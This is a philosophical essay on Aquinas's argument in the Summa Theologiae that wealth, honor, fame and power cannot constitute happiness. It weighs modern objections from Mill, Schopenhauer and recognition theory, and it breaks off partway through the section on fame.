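# Aquinas's argument that wealth, honor, fame, power and pleasure cannot constitute happiness

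## What Aquinas asks and the tests he uses

Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), a Dominican friar, was one of the leading theologians and philosophers of medieval Europe. His best-known work is the *Summa Theologiae*, a long, unfinished handbook of theology. At the start of its second part, where he turns from God to human conduct, he asks which good makes a human being happy. He considers eight candidates: wealth, honor, fame, power, the goods of the body, pleasure, the goods of the soul, and finally any created good, meaning any good other than God. He rejects all eight and concludes that only God can leave a person with nothing more to want.

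Aquinas is asking about *beatitudo*, which most translators render as "happiness", though one English version, *The Things That Man's Beatitude Lies In*, uses "beatitude". In the first line of the discussion, which a Latin-English edition heads *What Man's Happiness Consists In*, he defines happiness as attaining the last end. The last end is the goal for whose sake a person seeks everything else, and which they do not seek for the sake of anything further.

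A good mood is not part of that definition. *The Key to Happiness* (Shea and Dahm, 2025), a guide for students, explains happiness as living well and flourishing, a condition people can be mistaken about. Aquinas gives his own reason for distinguishing happiness from feeling in an earlier work (*Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III*, English text). A person who has settled on a false highest good desires, loves and enjoys it in just the same way as someone who has found the true one. If happiness were the enjoyment, true and false happiness would therefore be the same thing.

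Stenberg (2016), in *Aquinas on Happiness*, points out that for Aquinas a happy person enjoys what he or she is doing. Stenberg adds that the nearest modern idea is well-being, with "happy" reserved for those who are doing especially well, and notes that Aquinas uses a second Latin word, *felicitas*, almost always for the happiness of this life.

Aquinas wrote the *Summa* in short units called articles, each built around one yes-or-no question. He begins with objections, usually three, in favor of the answer he will reject. Then, after the words "On the contrary", he cites an authority or gives a brief argument against them. He introduces his own answer with "I answer that" and finishes by replying to the objections one at a time. In the article on wealth, one objection is that happiness includes all good things and money can get a person anything, so happiness must be wealth. Aquinas replies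 that money can get a person only things that are for sale.

A sentence's place in an article matters. For example, Aquinas's remark that the desire for money has no limit is probably the most familiar idea in the discussion, but it comes in a reply to an objection, and his main answer on wealth doesn't use it.

According to Brachtendorf (2016), in *Augustine and Aristotle in Aquinas' Doctrine of Happiness*, Aquinas was writing around 1270, shortly after finishing a detailed commentary on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. In his prologue to the whole work, he says it is for beginners in theology. They were also expected to read it in order, and question 2 of this part, which treats the eight candidates, makes little sense without question 1.

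### What question 1 supplies

Five claims carry over. Philosophers have disputed most of them, the single last end above all, but question 2 takes them as settled.

People want medicine for the sake of health, and health so that they can work and look after their families. Aquinas argues in article 4 that a series like this has to stop at a last end. If each goal draws its appeal from the next, then without a final goal nobody would want anything, and no action would ever be complete. He does allow endless series where the links are accidental, meaning that one goal just happens to follow another.

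Each person has only one last end (article 5). The last end is a person's complete good, so it must leave nothing else to desire. If someone had two last ends, each would leave the other to be desired, and neither would be complete. The last end could still have parts, as far as this article goes. Augustine had reported that some thinkers placed the last end in pleasure, repose, the gifts of nature and virtue, and Aquinas answers that they were treating the four as one complete good.

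Aquinas argues that people want everything else for the sake of their last end (article 6). They want each thing as a good, either as the complete good or as a step towards it. They need not have the last end constantly in mind, just as a traveller can walk towards a destination without thinking of it at every step. Even joking serves the last end, since it gives the joker some pleasure or rest.

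In article 7, Aquinas says that people agree on the notion of a last end but disagree about what fits it. Everyone wants to be fulfilled, but one person expects fulfilment from riches and another from pleasure. He compares this with taste. Everyone likes sweet things, but some like wine best and others honey, and the sweetest thing is the one that most pleases a person with good taste. In the same way, the most complete good is the one that a person with well-ordered desires takes as the last end. The popularity of a good is therefore weak evidence that it is the last end, and Aquinas makes this point in reply to an objector who notes how many people serve money.

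In article 8, "end" can mean either the thing a person wants or the attainment of that thing. A miser's end is money in the first sense and having money in the second. These are distinct, since he can want money without having it. Brachtendorf shows how much of the treatise depends on this distinction. Question 2 is about the thing wanted, and question 3 is about what attaining it amounts to. One critic, Josef Santeler, complained that Aquinas had ended up with two last ends, God and happiness. Brachtendorf replies that they are a single last end described in two ways. This seems right, because wanting money and wanting to have it are not separate goals.

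The distinction also explains how Aquinas can say without contradiction that happiness is a condition of the soul and that what makes a person happy lies outside the soul. The first statement is about attaining the thing that makes a person happy, and the second is about the thing itself. Pleasure fits this scheme awkwardly because it is already a state of the person who has it.

In questions 3 and 5, Aquinas also distinguishes perfect from imperfect happiness. Perfect happiness excludes every evil and leaves nothing to desire. He identifies it with seeing God's essence, and he holds that nobody can have it in this life or reach it by natural powers alone. Imperfect happiness is what people can have now, through virtuous activity and the contemplation of truth, and they can lose it. He thinks Aristotle was describing this kind. In question 2, Aquinas tests goods against perfect happiness,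 so a good that fails may still be worth having. It may even be necessary for imperfect happiness, which he says requires whatever collection of goods is enough for the best activity of this life.

### Where the candidates come from

Aristotle had already considered several of the goods on Aquinas's list in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, book I, chapter 5, where he surveys the kinds of life that people take to be happy. Most people choose pleasure. People active in politics choose honor, or perhaps virtue, though Aristotle objects that a person could have virtue while asleep or suffering terribly. He postpones discussing the life of contemplation and briefly dismisses the life of money-making, because wealth is useful for getting something else. The chapter already contains Aquinas's main argument against wealth and his point that honor depends on the people who give it.

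The other model is Boethius, a Roman statesman who wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy* in prison before his execution in about 524. In book III, Philosophy, personified as a woman, discusses wealth, high office, power, fame and bodily pleasure with the prisoner. She tells him that people pursue these because they want self-sufficiency, respect, strength, renown and joy, which people mistakenly treat as separate goods but are really aspects of a single good, God. Aquinas quotes the *Consolation* in the articles on wealth, fame, power and pleasure.

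His third source was his own earlier *Summa contra Gentiles*, which contains a longer list. He wrote that work between 1259 and 1264, according to a Columbia College text of *The Summa Against the Gentiles*.

| Text | Order of candidates |
|---|---|
| Aristotle, *Ethics* I.5 | pleasure, honor, virtue, wealth |
| Boethius, *Consolation* III | wealth, high office, power, fame, bodily pleasure, then briefly the body's strength and beauty |
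| *Summa contra Gentiles* III.27–36 | bodily pleasure, honor, fame, wealth, power, goods of the body, the senses, moral virtue, prudence, art |
| *Summa Theologiae* I-II, question 2 | wealth, honor, fame, power, goods of the body, pleasure, goods of the soul, any created good |

The final version follows Boethius closely on the external goods but reverses the order of fame and power. Aquinas also keeps the comparison with animals. Boethius had asked whether anyone could surpass an elephant in size, and Aquinas notes that elephants outlive humans.

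The earlier list opens with a chapter titled *That the Happiness of Man does not consist in Bodily Pleasures*, probably because the previous chapter had just argued that no act of the will, including delight, constitutes happiness. The later list starts outside the person, with possessions and other people's opinions, then moves inwards to the body and the soul, and finally goes beyond the person. It is also tidier, because the *Summa Theologiae* moves most of the material on activities into a separate question, question 3. The earlier work mixes activities, such as exercising prudence, with things, such as money.

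The most important change is at the end. The earlier list stops when one activity remains, the contemplation of truth, and in *The Ultimate Felicity of Man Consists in the Contemplation of God* Aquinas describes the elimination as a proof "by way of induction" of something he had already proved by argument. An elimination works only if its list is complete, and neither of his lists includes friendship. Article 8 of the later version fills the gap by arguing about every created good at once. The conclusion about God therefore rests on that one article. The first seven can show why particular goods fail, but a reader could accept all seven and still think happiness lies in a good they don't cover.

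Aquinas also inherited two definitions of happiness. Boethius called it a state that is complete because it brings all good things together, and Aristotle called it an activity in accordance with virtue. Aquinas keeps both because, he says, Boethius gave the general notion of happiness and Aristotle said what puts a person in that state.

### The eight tests

Aquinas rejects each candidate because it lacks some feature that the last end must have. He never lists these features. Shea and Dahm have collected eight of them from the articles:

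- Finality: happiness is the end towards which all action aims, and never a means.
- Intrinsic value: it is good in itself, apart from its relation to anything else.
- Purity: it is wholly good and has no part in evil.
- Internality: it involves a person's own intellect and will, and does not come wholly from outside.
- Authenticity: it is a real good, whatever anybody believes about it.
- Stability: it lasts, and the person who has it cannot lose it.
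- Self-sufficiency: it is enough by itself to satisfy every natural desire for what is good.
- Completeness: it includes all the lesser human goods and lacks none that is essential.

Purity covers three requirements. Happiness must contain no evil (purity of condition), be impossible to use for evil (purity of cause), and never harm the person who has it (purity of effect). Power most plainly fails the second requirement, since tyrants have it too.

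Shea and Dahm discuss honor and fame together. The table below assigns their tests for those two goods to whichever article supplies the argument.

| Article | Candidate | Tests, following Shea and Dahm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wealth | finality, intrinsic value |
| 2 | Honor | internality, intrinsic value |
| 3 | Fame | intrinsic value, authenticity, stability |
| 4 | Power | finality, purity (condition and cause) |
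| 4, general arguments | All four of the above | purity (all three senses), self-sufficiency, internality |
| 5 | Goods of the body | finality, completeness |
| 6 | Pleasure | finality, intrinsic value |
| 7 | Goods of the soul | finality, self-sufficiency |
| 8 | Any created good | completeness, self-sufficiency |

The general arguments in article 4 treat wealth, honor, fame and power together. Aquinas calls these the goods of fortune because they depend on outside causes and very often on luck.

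The scheme is useful for going through the candidates, but it makes the tests look more equal than they are. Aquinas uses finality in five of the eight articles and stability only once, in a reply to an objection about fame. The entry for pleasure also needs care, because he grants in a reply that people want delight for its own sake, so pleasure cannot fail the test of finality in the way that money does. He says that perfect happiness contains all goods by uniting a person with their source, and does not need each of them separately, so completeness is easy to misread as a life with every good thing in it.

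Stenberg offers a simpler reading, in which Aquinas starts from a single idea, that happiness is a human being's complete good, and repeats it in at least four of the eight articles. It follows that happiness must satisfy all desire and perfect the person who has it. Stenberg sorts Aquinas's rejections by which of these requirements each good fails to meet. The goods of fortune, the goods of the soul and created goods generally fail the first. The goods of the body fail the second, as do wealth and power again. Pleasure is in neither group, which is some evidence that Aquinas's case against it is of a different kind.

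Stenberg's version is the better guide for critics of the argument because it shows which tests depend on the same premise. Aquinas defends stability in question 5 by saying that people naturally want to keep the good they have, and that the fear of losing it would trouble them. Stability therefore follows from the demand that happiness satisfy every desire. A critic who rejects that demand removes the basis for both stability and self-sufficiency, and weakens the case for completeness. The finality test would still hold, and so would the main argument against wealth, which depends on it.

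### Three charges against wealth

The thought that money cannot make people happy covers at least three different claims, and Aquinas makes all of them in different places.

In the main answer of article 1, Aquinas says that people want wealth only as a means to other things. They want money to buy food, clothing and housing, and they want those to sustain their lives. Because this is a claim about why people want wealth, it would hold even if every rich person were delighted with being rich.

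Aquinas's second general argument in article 4 is that wealth is insufficient, because a person can have it and still lack goods that a human being needs, such as wisdom and bodily health. This argument also applies to many things that are not instrumental. People want friends for their own sake, for example, but a person with good friends can still be seriously ill.

In his reply to the third objection in article 1, Aquinas claims that wealth never satisfies. Once people have such goods, he says, they think less of them and start wanting others, because they learn from having them that they are not enough. This is a claim about how desire changes over time, and it is the only one of the three that a study of rich people's wants could straightforwardly confirm or refute.

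A rich man who is foolish but perfectly content would be a counterexample to the third charge, at least if it is meant to apply to everyone. He would not be a counterexample to the second, since he lacks wisdom whether or not he misses it, or to the first, since he may be content with his money and still value it only for what it buys.

Aquinas separates natural wealth, the things that meet bodily needs, from artificial wealth, which is money. He says the desire for natural wealth is limited because a certain amount is enough to meet those needs, while the desire for money is unlimited because it serves a disordered, unrestrained craving. Yet he also says that people come to despise all temporal goods once they have them, and these presumably include natural wealth such as bread. The two statements are compatible if a person can have enough bread and still find that it was not what he was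 looking for.

The objector argues that riches must be the highest good because the desire for riches, like the desire for the highest good, never ends. Aquinas accepts that both desires are unlimited, and he does not think endless desire is a defect in itself. But the more fully people possess the highest good, the better they know it and the more they love it, whereas people who get rich begin to want something else.

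## Wealth

Wealth probably comes first on Aquinas's list because so many people would choose it, according to Budziszewski's *Commentary on Thomas Aquinas's Treatise on Happiness and Ultimate Purpose* (2020). Motives such as the fear of not having enough, the wish for status and the love of power also strengthen the desire for riches.

The three objections in article 1 offer better reasons for choosing wealth. The last end should be whatever has the strongest hold on people's affections, and Ecclesiastes says that all things obey money. Happiness should also bring all good things together, and Aristotle described money as a kind of guarantee that its owner can have whatever he wants in exchange. Finally, the desire for the highest good should never run out, and Ecclesiastes says that a greedy man never has enough money.

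The most persuasive modern defence develops the point about exchange. In *The Wisdom of Life*, the nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer points out that food is good only for someone who is hungry, and medicine only for someone who is ill. Money can be exchanged for whatever its owner wants, so he calls it the only absolutely good thing. The American political philosopher John Rawls made a more modest claim for wealth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he counted income and wealth among the all-purpose means that people need to pursue their interests and keep their self-respect. Rawls argued that a just society guarantees everyone a minimum of these means, and he did not think happiness lay in them. But his idea helps the advocate of wealth, because people disagree about what makes a life good and money is useful to nearly all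 of them, including those who haven't made up their minds.

### The argument from means and ends

Aquinas's main answer runs as follows.

1. Happiness is the last end, which people do not seek for the sake of anything further.
2. People seek natural wealth, such as food, clothing, housing and transport, in order to sustain human life.
3. Natural wealth therefore serves the human being and cannot be a human being's last end.
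4. People seek artificial wealth, which is money, only in order to get natural wealth.
5. Money is therefore even less like a last end than natural wealth is.
6. All wealth is either natural or artificial, so happiness does not lie in wealth.

Premise 4 is too narrow. People also spend money on concerts and tuition, and a family with savings benefits from them before spending anything. Schopenhauer himself advises anyone with a fortune to treat it as a bulwark against misfortune. The premise can easily be broadened to say that people want money for the sake of something else, whether they get that by spending the money or by keeping it.

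With this change, the argument also works against the modern defence. Something that serves every aim is still only a means, and someone with no other aims would have no use for it. It may be sensible to get money before deciding what to do with one's life, but one still has to decide.

### Aristotle on wealth-getting

Aquinas takes the distinction between natural and artificial wealth from book I of Aristotle's *Politics*. Aristotle argues there that some ways of getting wealth are part of running a household, because a household needs a store of useful things. He calls these things true riches and thinks a good life requires only a limited amount of them, just as any craft needs only so many tools.

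The other kind of wealth-getting grew out of exchange. A person can wear a shoe or trade it for food. In early barter, people swapped what they had too much of for what they lacked, and they stopped when they had enough. Coins made it easier to trade over distances, and they also let people buy and sell just to get more coins, which has no natural stopping point. Yet a man with plenty of coins could still starve, like Midas, whose touch turned everything set before him into gold.

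Aristotle argues that people pursue ends without limit, but pursue means only as far as the end requires. A doctor sets no limit on how healthy a patient should become, but prescribes only as much medicine as health requires. Likewise, a trader who makes money his end will want it without limit. Aristotle thinks people easily come to treat money as an end because household managers and traders both use it. Many also want only to go on living, or confuse living well with bodily enjoyment, which seems to depend on property.

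The principle needs a qualification. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* compares all-purpose means to climbing boots, since nobody needs two pairs to climb one mountain, but adds that this reasoning suits only aims that either succeed or fail outright. Many aims can be achieved to varying degrees. Someone who wants to relieve poverty, for example, could use almost any amount of money without wanting it for itself. An unlimited desire for money therefore does not prove that a person has made money an end.

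### Endless desire

The third objection argues that happiness consists in wealth because the desire for wealth, like the desire for the highest good, is endless. Aquinas grants that both desires are endless, but the inference is still a fallacy, since two different things can share a feature. He could not argue from endless desire alone that money cannot make people happy, as modern readers tend to, because he expects people who possess the highest good to go on desiring it. In support, he quotes Ecclesiasticus, "They that eat me shall yet hunger".

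In question 30, *Concupiscence*, which is about desire for what is pleasant to the senses, Aquinas explains why only the desire for money has no limit. A person may want one meal after another forever, because food runs out and hunger returns, but never wants an infinite amount of food at once. The desire for riches involves reason, which can always go further, as it can always add to a number. A person can therefore want simply to be as rich as possible.

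Aquinas then gives Aristotle's explanation as an alternative, which adds a qualification that article 1 lacks. On this explanation, people want riches without limit only if they take riches as their end. Those who want them for the necessities of life want only enough. Aquinas says that the same reasoning applies to other objects of desire, so a person could also want houses without limit, although houses are natural wealth.

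Aquinas's other contrast is that people love the highest good more once they possess it, but despise riches once they have them and want something else. In both cases people come to know what they possess, and what they learn about wealth is disappointing, which counts against it.

A miser values the money he has and wants more of it, which conflicts with Aquinas's claim that people despise wealth once they possess it and seek something else. Aquinas could reply that a man who wants to be as rich as possible never has as much as he wanted, so he never learns from experience that he was wrong. That is plausible, but it means that only some rich people learn from having wealth that it doesn't satisfy them.

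There is also a problem with how Aquinas uses scripture. In both question 30 and article 1, he quotes Jesus's remark to a woman at a well that whoever drinks its water will thirst again. In question 30 he takes this to mean that bodily goods run out, and in article 1 that they disappoint. But the return of a desire does not show that its object disappointed, since someone can enjoy dinner and still be hungry the next day.

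Schopenhauer offers a rival explanation of why the rich want more. He compares riches to sea water, which makes people thirstier the more they drink. He argues that people's satisfaction depends on what they get relative to what they expect, and that good fortune raises their expectations. Their delight lasts only while their expectations are growing. After a loss, their expectations shrink and they return to much the same mood as before. If he is right, a rich man's restlessness comes from the way expectations adjust and might follow any gain, whereas Aquinas's argument requires it to come from an insight into wealth. The research on income discussed later bears on how often wealth leaves people wanting more.

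Aquinas's claim is also too broad when he extends it to all temporal goods. People often love friends and pieces of music more as they get to know them better, which he treats as distinguishing the highest good. His claim is more plausible for money, because there is little about money to get to know.

Economists also tend to treat desire as endless. Hirschfeld (2014), in *On the Relationship Between Finite and Infinite Goods*, says that Aquinas agrees but thinks people should respond by putting finite goods in order, not by accumulating one after another. First Things' *Thomistic Economics* adds that someone moving along an infinite series always remains infinitely far from its end, which makes progress in a sense illusory. This criticism assumes that a life has an end to reach. An economist who thinks lives are only better or worse, and never complete, can count each step as a real gain.

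### The miser as a counterexample

Premise 4 says that people want money only for the sake of something else. The best-known challenge comes from Mill's *Utilitarianism*, which defends the view that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. Mill says that money was originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, but that people associate it with the things it buys until they want it for itself. He adds that they often want to possess it more than to use it, and that their desire for it can keep growing while their desires for the things it could buy fade. This last observation is the strongest objection to the premise, because people who wanted money only for what it buys should lose interest in it as they lose interest in those things.

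In question 30 Aquinas mentions people who have riches as their end, so he can hardly have meant in article 1 that nobody does. He is easier to defend if the premise is about where money gets its value. Shea and Dahm find two tests in article 1, finality and intrinsic value, and a miser's money passes only the first. The miser wants it for the sake of nothing further, but it still has no value of its own, as Mill concedes when he compares money with pebbles.

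Mill thinks that wanting something for its own sake can make it part of a person's happiness, and Aquinas disagrees. Mill also holds that the only evidence that anything is desirable is that people desire it. In his reply to the first objection, Aquinas says that only foolish people think everything obeys money, because they know no goods except those it can buy, and that we should take our view of human goods from the wise. This reply is weak by itself, since a miser could say that the wise are those who appreciate money. Aquinas needs a way to recognise wise people that doesn't already assume wealth is a lesser good.

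The philosopher G. E. Moore attacked Mill's account in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and Moore asks how coins could be part of a pleasant feeling. Moore accuses Mill of confusing what people desire with what is desirable, and of erasing the distinction between means and ends that Mill's own theory depends on.

A more charitable reading is that the miser's happiness includes the pleasure of owning money, not the money itself. In his later discussion of avarice ("covetousness" in the English Dominicans' translation, *The Summa Theologica*, 1947), Aquinas says that a miser enjoys thinking of himself as the owner of riches, and that this is a pleasure of the soul, not of the body. On this reading, the miser better illustrates the view that happiness lies in pleasure than the view that it lies in wealth, because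 he would enjoy himself just as much if a thief replaced his gold with convincing fakes.

The miser therefore shows that premise 4 is false as a description of what everybody wants, but not as a claim about why money is worth having.

### What money cannot buy

Against the second objection, Aquinas quotes Proverbs on the fool who has riches but cannot buy wisdom. The objector might answer that money buys teachers, books and free time. These give the fool a chance to become wise, but he still has to learn to understand things himself. He could also hire a wise adviser and enjoy many of the practical benefits of wisdom while remaining a fool. Aquinas's reply is therefore weaker against someone who only wants good decisions than against someone who wants to be wise.

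The objection would fail even if everything were for sale. A person can spend money only once, so a sum that could buy any one of a thousand things cannot buy them all, and he has to part with it to get any of them. In the "On the contrary" of article 1, Aquinas says that happiness is something to keep, whereas riches, as he quotes Boethius, shine more when people give them out than when they pile them up. Security is a partial exception, since savings provide it while unspent.

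Aquinas nonetheless takes seriously the appeal of the idea that wealth is happiness. In his discussion of avarice, he says that money contains all things "virtually", meaning that it can obtain them, at least where goods of the senses are concerned. Money therefore resembles happiness, because its owner seems to need nothing else. For this reason he calls avarice a capital vice, one that gives rise to many others.

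### The proper use of wealth

None of this yet shows that wealth cannot be part of happiness. People want health partly so that they can work, but they also want it for itself, and Mill says that health and music are parts of happiness as well as means to it. Aquinas too speaks of "parts of beatitude" in *The Things That Man's Beatitude Lies In*, meaning goods that have some share in happiness. So a means can also be part of happiness, but something that is only a means cannot, and under the repaired premise 4 money is only a means.

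In question 4 (*Whether any external goods are necessary for happiness?*), Aquinas says that the imperfect happiness of this life does require such goods. They are its instruments rather than part of its essence, because this happiness consists in virtuous activity. Generous people, for example, need something to give, but the good lies in the giving. This is persuasive if happiness is an activity. However, someone who thinks of happiness as a collection of goods could reasonably include a home in it, and the finality test alone would not prove them wrong.

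Aquinas says that people need food and other bodily necessities for both contemplation and an active life, and that an active life needs many other things as well. Perfect happiness needs no external goods, because these goods support the animal body and the activities people carry out with it, and he thinks that those who see God will either be souls without bodies or have spiritual bodies. The food, treasure and kingdoms that the Bible promises the saints are therefore metaphors, in which wealth stands for the fact that God is enough for a human being.

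If wealth is an instrument, there can be a right amount of it. In discussing avarice, Aquinas refers back to article 1 for the premise that external goods are useful for an end, then argues that they should be in proportion to that end, as medicine is to health. People should seek as much wealth as they need to live in keeping with their condition of life, and avarice is wanting or keeping more than that. Schopenhauer doubts that anyone can define a reasonable limit, since no fixed amount satisfies everybody. Aquinas sets the limit by need, so it does not have to be the amount that satisfies a person. But his standard is vague, and it seems to allow great wealth to anyone who already has a high position in life.

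Aquinas distinguishes taking or keeping too much, which wrongs other people, from loving money too much, which disorders a person's own affections even if they never steal. He argues that the first wrongs others because many people cannot possess the same temporal goods at once, so one person cannot have too much without another having too little. That is true of a loaf of bread, but production and trade can increase total wealth. His case against loving money too much depends instead on money being a means, and he adds that such love makes people restless by filling them with needless anxiety. He does not count wanting honors or pleasures as avarice in the strict sense, even though money can obtain them, because people want them for reasons other than their usefulness.

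## Honor, fame and power

Aristotle remarks in book IV of the *Ethics* that people who have power and wealth hope to win honor with them. Honor therefore looks closer than wealth to being a last end, so Aquinas needs a new argument against it.

Aquinas uses "honor" to mean the reverence people show someone for something excellent about them. Fame, which he also calls glory, can reach much further, since people may know of and praise someone they have never met.

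### The case for honor

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that cultivated people with political careers take honor to be the good, because honor is roughly what a political life aims at. A statesman who governs well may not get rich or enjoy the work, but he earns the regard of his fellow citizens.

In article 2, one objector notes that Aristotle calls both happiness and honor the reward of virtue, and infers that they are the same. Another points out that honor belongs to God and to the most excellent beings, as happiness does. The most persuasive objection is that people accept every other kind of loss to avoid losing their honor. Men who fought duels over an insult, for example, were ready to lose their lives.

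### Honor as a sign of excellence

Aquinas first argues that honor cannot be happiness because happiness exists in the happy person, while honor exists in the people who give it, since the reverence is theirs. He takes this point from Aristotle, who objected that honor depends more on the givers than on the receiver, whereas we expect the good to be our own and hard to take away.

Aquinas's point that honor exists in those who give it proves less than it seems to, because he thinks that what makes people happy also lies outside them. The argument would be stronger if it compared attaining God with attaining honor. Seeing God is something a person does, whereas people can be honored without being involved at all, as when a town puts up a statue to a woman who died a century ago or to a living woman who never hears about it.

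Aquinas's main answer is that people honor someone for an excellence that person already has, so honor is a sign of that excellence. The most important human excellence is happiness, along with the lesser goods that have some share in it. Honor can therefore follow from happiness, but happiness cannot lie "principally" in honor. The same reasoning answers the objection about God, since people owe God honor but do not make God excellent by giving it.

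Aquinas's premise that honor is a sign of excellence in the person honored is false as a description of what people do, because they also honor birth, rank and money. *Two Concepts of Honour in Aristotle*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, distinguishes conventional honor, which depends on public opinion, from natural honor, which true goodness inspires. Aquinas's premise fits natural honor. He could still say that conventional honor is an unreliable sign of excellence. For example, a courtier who bows to a stupid duke makes a gesture that signifies excellence, even though the duke lacks it.

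Aquinas answers the objection that honor is the reward of virtue with Aristotle's description of the proud man. This man accepts honor from good people because they have nothing greater to give him, but he despises honor given by just anyone or for trivial reasons. Aquinas adds that the real reward of virtue is happiness, and that doing good deeds for the sake of honor would be ambition rather than virtue.

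Aquinas argues that people want honor so strongly because they naturally desire happiness. They want to believe that they are excellent or happy, so they look for honor from the wise, whose judgment they trust. Aristotle had noticed the same thing about politicians, who want to be honored for their virtue by intelligent people who know them. He concluded that by the politicians' own standards, virtue is better than honor.

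People care who honors them and why, which is good evidence that honor is not enough by itself but weaker evidence that it is worth having only as a sign of excellence. A person may want friends only if they are sincere, without wanting them as a means to sincerity. Similarly, someone could want honor for its own sake but only when it is deserved. People do not always seek honor for reassurance, either. A chemist who is sure that she made a discovery will still be angry if a colleague gets the credit, although she has no doubts about her ability.

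### Recognition theory

Some modern philosophers, the best known being the German philosopher Axel Honneth, think that other people's regard does far more than confirm qualities a person already has. In *Patterns of Intersubjective Recognition* (Honneth, 1995), he draws on Hegel and the American social psychologist George Herbert Mead to argue that people learn to relate to themselves by seeing themselves from the standpoint of those they deal with. In *Recognition and the Human Life-Form*, Ikäheimo (2022) summarizes the theory as saying that love gives people trust in themselves, respect gives them self-respect, and esteem for their contributions gives them self-esteem, and that people need enough of all these to flourish.

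Honneth's account of respect relies on a thought experiment by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. Feinberg imagines a place called Nowheresville, where people are unusually kind to each other. He then gives them a sense of duty and a system of law, so that they live at least as well as people in actual societies. But nobody there has rights, so people may receive everything they need but cannot claim any of it as their due. Feinberg thinks that having rights is what allows people to "look others in the eye" and feel that they are anyone's equal. Honneth concludes that the inhabitants would have no chance to develop self-respect.

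He admits that this is a conceptual claim with no empirical support so far, because self-respect becomes visible mainly when people lack it. His nearest thing to evidence is the literature of the American civil rights movement, whose writers described the shame of having fewer rights than others.

Much of this is not about honor in Aquinas's sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, the premodern idea of honor, which attached to people as members of a group in a hierarchy, later split into equal respect for everyone capable of autonomy and esteem for individual achievement. The people of Nowheresville lack equal respect. Nobody has to excel to deserve it, so it is not a sign of excellence, and Aquinas's account of honor does not cover it.

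Esteem is much closer to what Aquinas means by honor. Honneth thinks that people can feel valuable only if they know that others recognize them for accomplishments that not everybody shares. If he is right, esteem does more than signify excellence. A boy whose teacher praises his drawings may gain the confidence to draw more and become good at it, so the praise helps produce the excellence it was supposed to signify. Still, something that helps cause a good is not the good itself. Ikäheimo describes self-esteem as a psychological resource that people need in order to flourish. On that description, recognition is necessary in the way food and housing are, but it serves something further.

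The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* contrasts two models of recognition. On the response model, recognizing someone means acknowledging features the person already has, while on the generation model, recognition gives the person those features. Aquinas holds a response model of honor. To show that happiness lies in honor, a recognition theorist would need the stronger claim made by the generation model, since only that model contradicts his view.

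If other people's respect gave a person moral standing, as the generation model implies, then a society that refused to respect a minority would not be making a mistake about them, since they would have no standing to overlook. Honneth's own definition of self-respect avoids this awkward consequence. It says that people can respect themselves "because one deserves the respect of everyone else", and a person can deserve respect without getting it.

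Recognition theorists also share Aristotle's view that it matters who does the recognizing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a king who punishes any subject who fails to acknowledge his superiority. He gets no meaningful recognition, because his subjects have not chosen to value him. Hegel's master similarly wants recognition from a slave whom he regards as less than human, so the slave's opinion is worthless to him. Expectations of recognition can also be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a mediocre painter who expects people to see him as a genius and may feel slighted when they judge him correctly.

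The hardest cases are those in which recognition is sincere and raises people's self-esteem, but for a doubtful reason. A household may praise a maid for being dutiful. Some philosophers think this is good for her because it strengthens her sense of her own worth, while others think it weakens her will to resist. Both sides can agree that the praise raises her self-esteem but disagree about whether it does her any good, and they cannot settle this by measuring how much honor she receives.

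Recognition theorists can also exaggerate how much people depend on others' regard. The encyclopedia entry suggests that people can withstand a society's contempt by drawing on the security of a happy childhood, the respect of fellow members of a movement, or the thought that a better society would one day recognize them. But each of these is still recognition from somebody, real or imagined. The examples show that people can do without public approval but leave open whether anyone can do without approval altogether.

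Recognition theory gives Aquinas most trouble when it treats mutual recognition as worth having for its own sake. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sees this value in the relationship between people who act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They value recognition as more than evidence of their own merit, so the argument that honor is a sign does not apply to them. However, this relationship depends as much on giving recognition as on getting it. It is more like friendship, which Aquinas left off his list, than like the honor of a statesman.

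So recognition theory refutes the claim that being honored and respected is only a sign of a person's excellence, but it is compatible with the claim that happiness does not lie principally in honor.

### Fame

Aquinas defines glory as clear knowledge together with praise. He credits the definition to Ambrose, a fourth-century bishop of Milan, although it comes from Augustine.

The best reason for choosing fame is that it can last. An objector argues that happiness must be the most stable of goods, and that fame gives people a kind of eternity. A composer loses his money and health when he dies, but orchestras may play his music for centuries. Another objector says that goodness naturally spreads, and that glory spreads a person's goodness to other minds better than anything else.

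The main answer in article 3 depends on the direction of causation:

1. Glory consists in other people's knowing a person's good and praising it.
2. The things that human beings know cause their knowledge of them.
3. When people know that someone is happy, that person's happiness therefore helps to cause their knowledge.
4. So their knowledge cannot be what causes the happiness.

Aquinas thinks that God's knowledge, unlike human knowledge, causes the good in creatures. God knows them in something like the way an architect knows a house. The architect has the idea first and the house is built from it, whereas a visitor gets the idea from the house. Aquinas therefore accepts that happiness depends on the glory a person has with God, and he interprets Paul's promise of glory to the saints, which another objector had quoted, in the same way. In the terms of recognition theory, God's approval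 generates a person's good, while human praise only responds to it.

Aquinas is right that knowing a fact cannot make it true. But fame can cause other goods. A painter known for her early work may get commissions that make her later work better. Her fame then causes some of her excellence, though not the excellence that first made her famous.

Some facts about a person depend on what others believe. A person is a celebrity, for example, only because enough people have heard of him. Aquinas has to assume that happiness is different, as Shea and Dahm's test of authenticity requires. That assumption seems safe enough, since nobody becomes wise or healthy through a change in public opinion.

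An advocate of fame could accept all this and still say that fame does not need to produce happiness, because it is itself what makes a life go well. Achilles was brave before anyone sang about him, but it does not follow that the songs added nothing to his life. The order of causation alone does not answer this objection. Aquinas also needs the premise he used against honor, that a person's good has to be in that person.

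Aquinas points out that praise can be false, because people often make mistakes, especially about particular matters such as what somebody did. He quotes Boethius's remark that many people have won a great name through the false opinions of the crowd, and that anyone who receives such praise must blush to hear it. The argument does not depend on the blushing, and a vain man who believed the praise would not blush.

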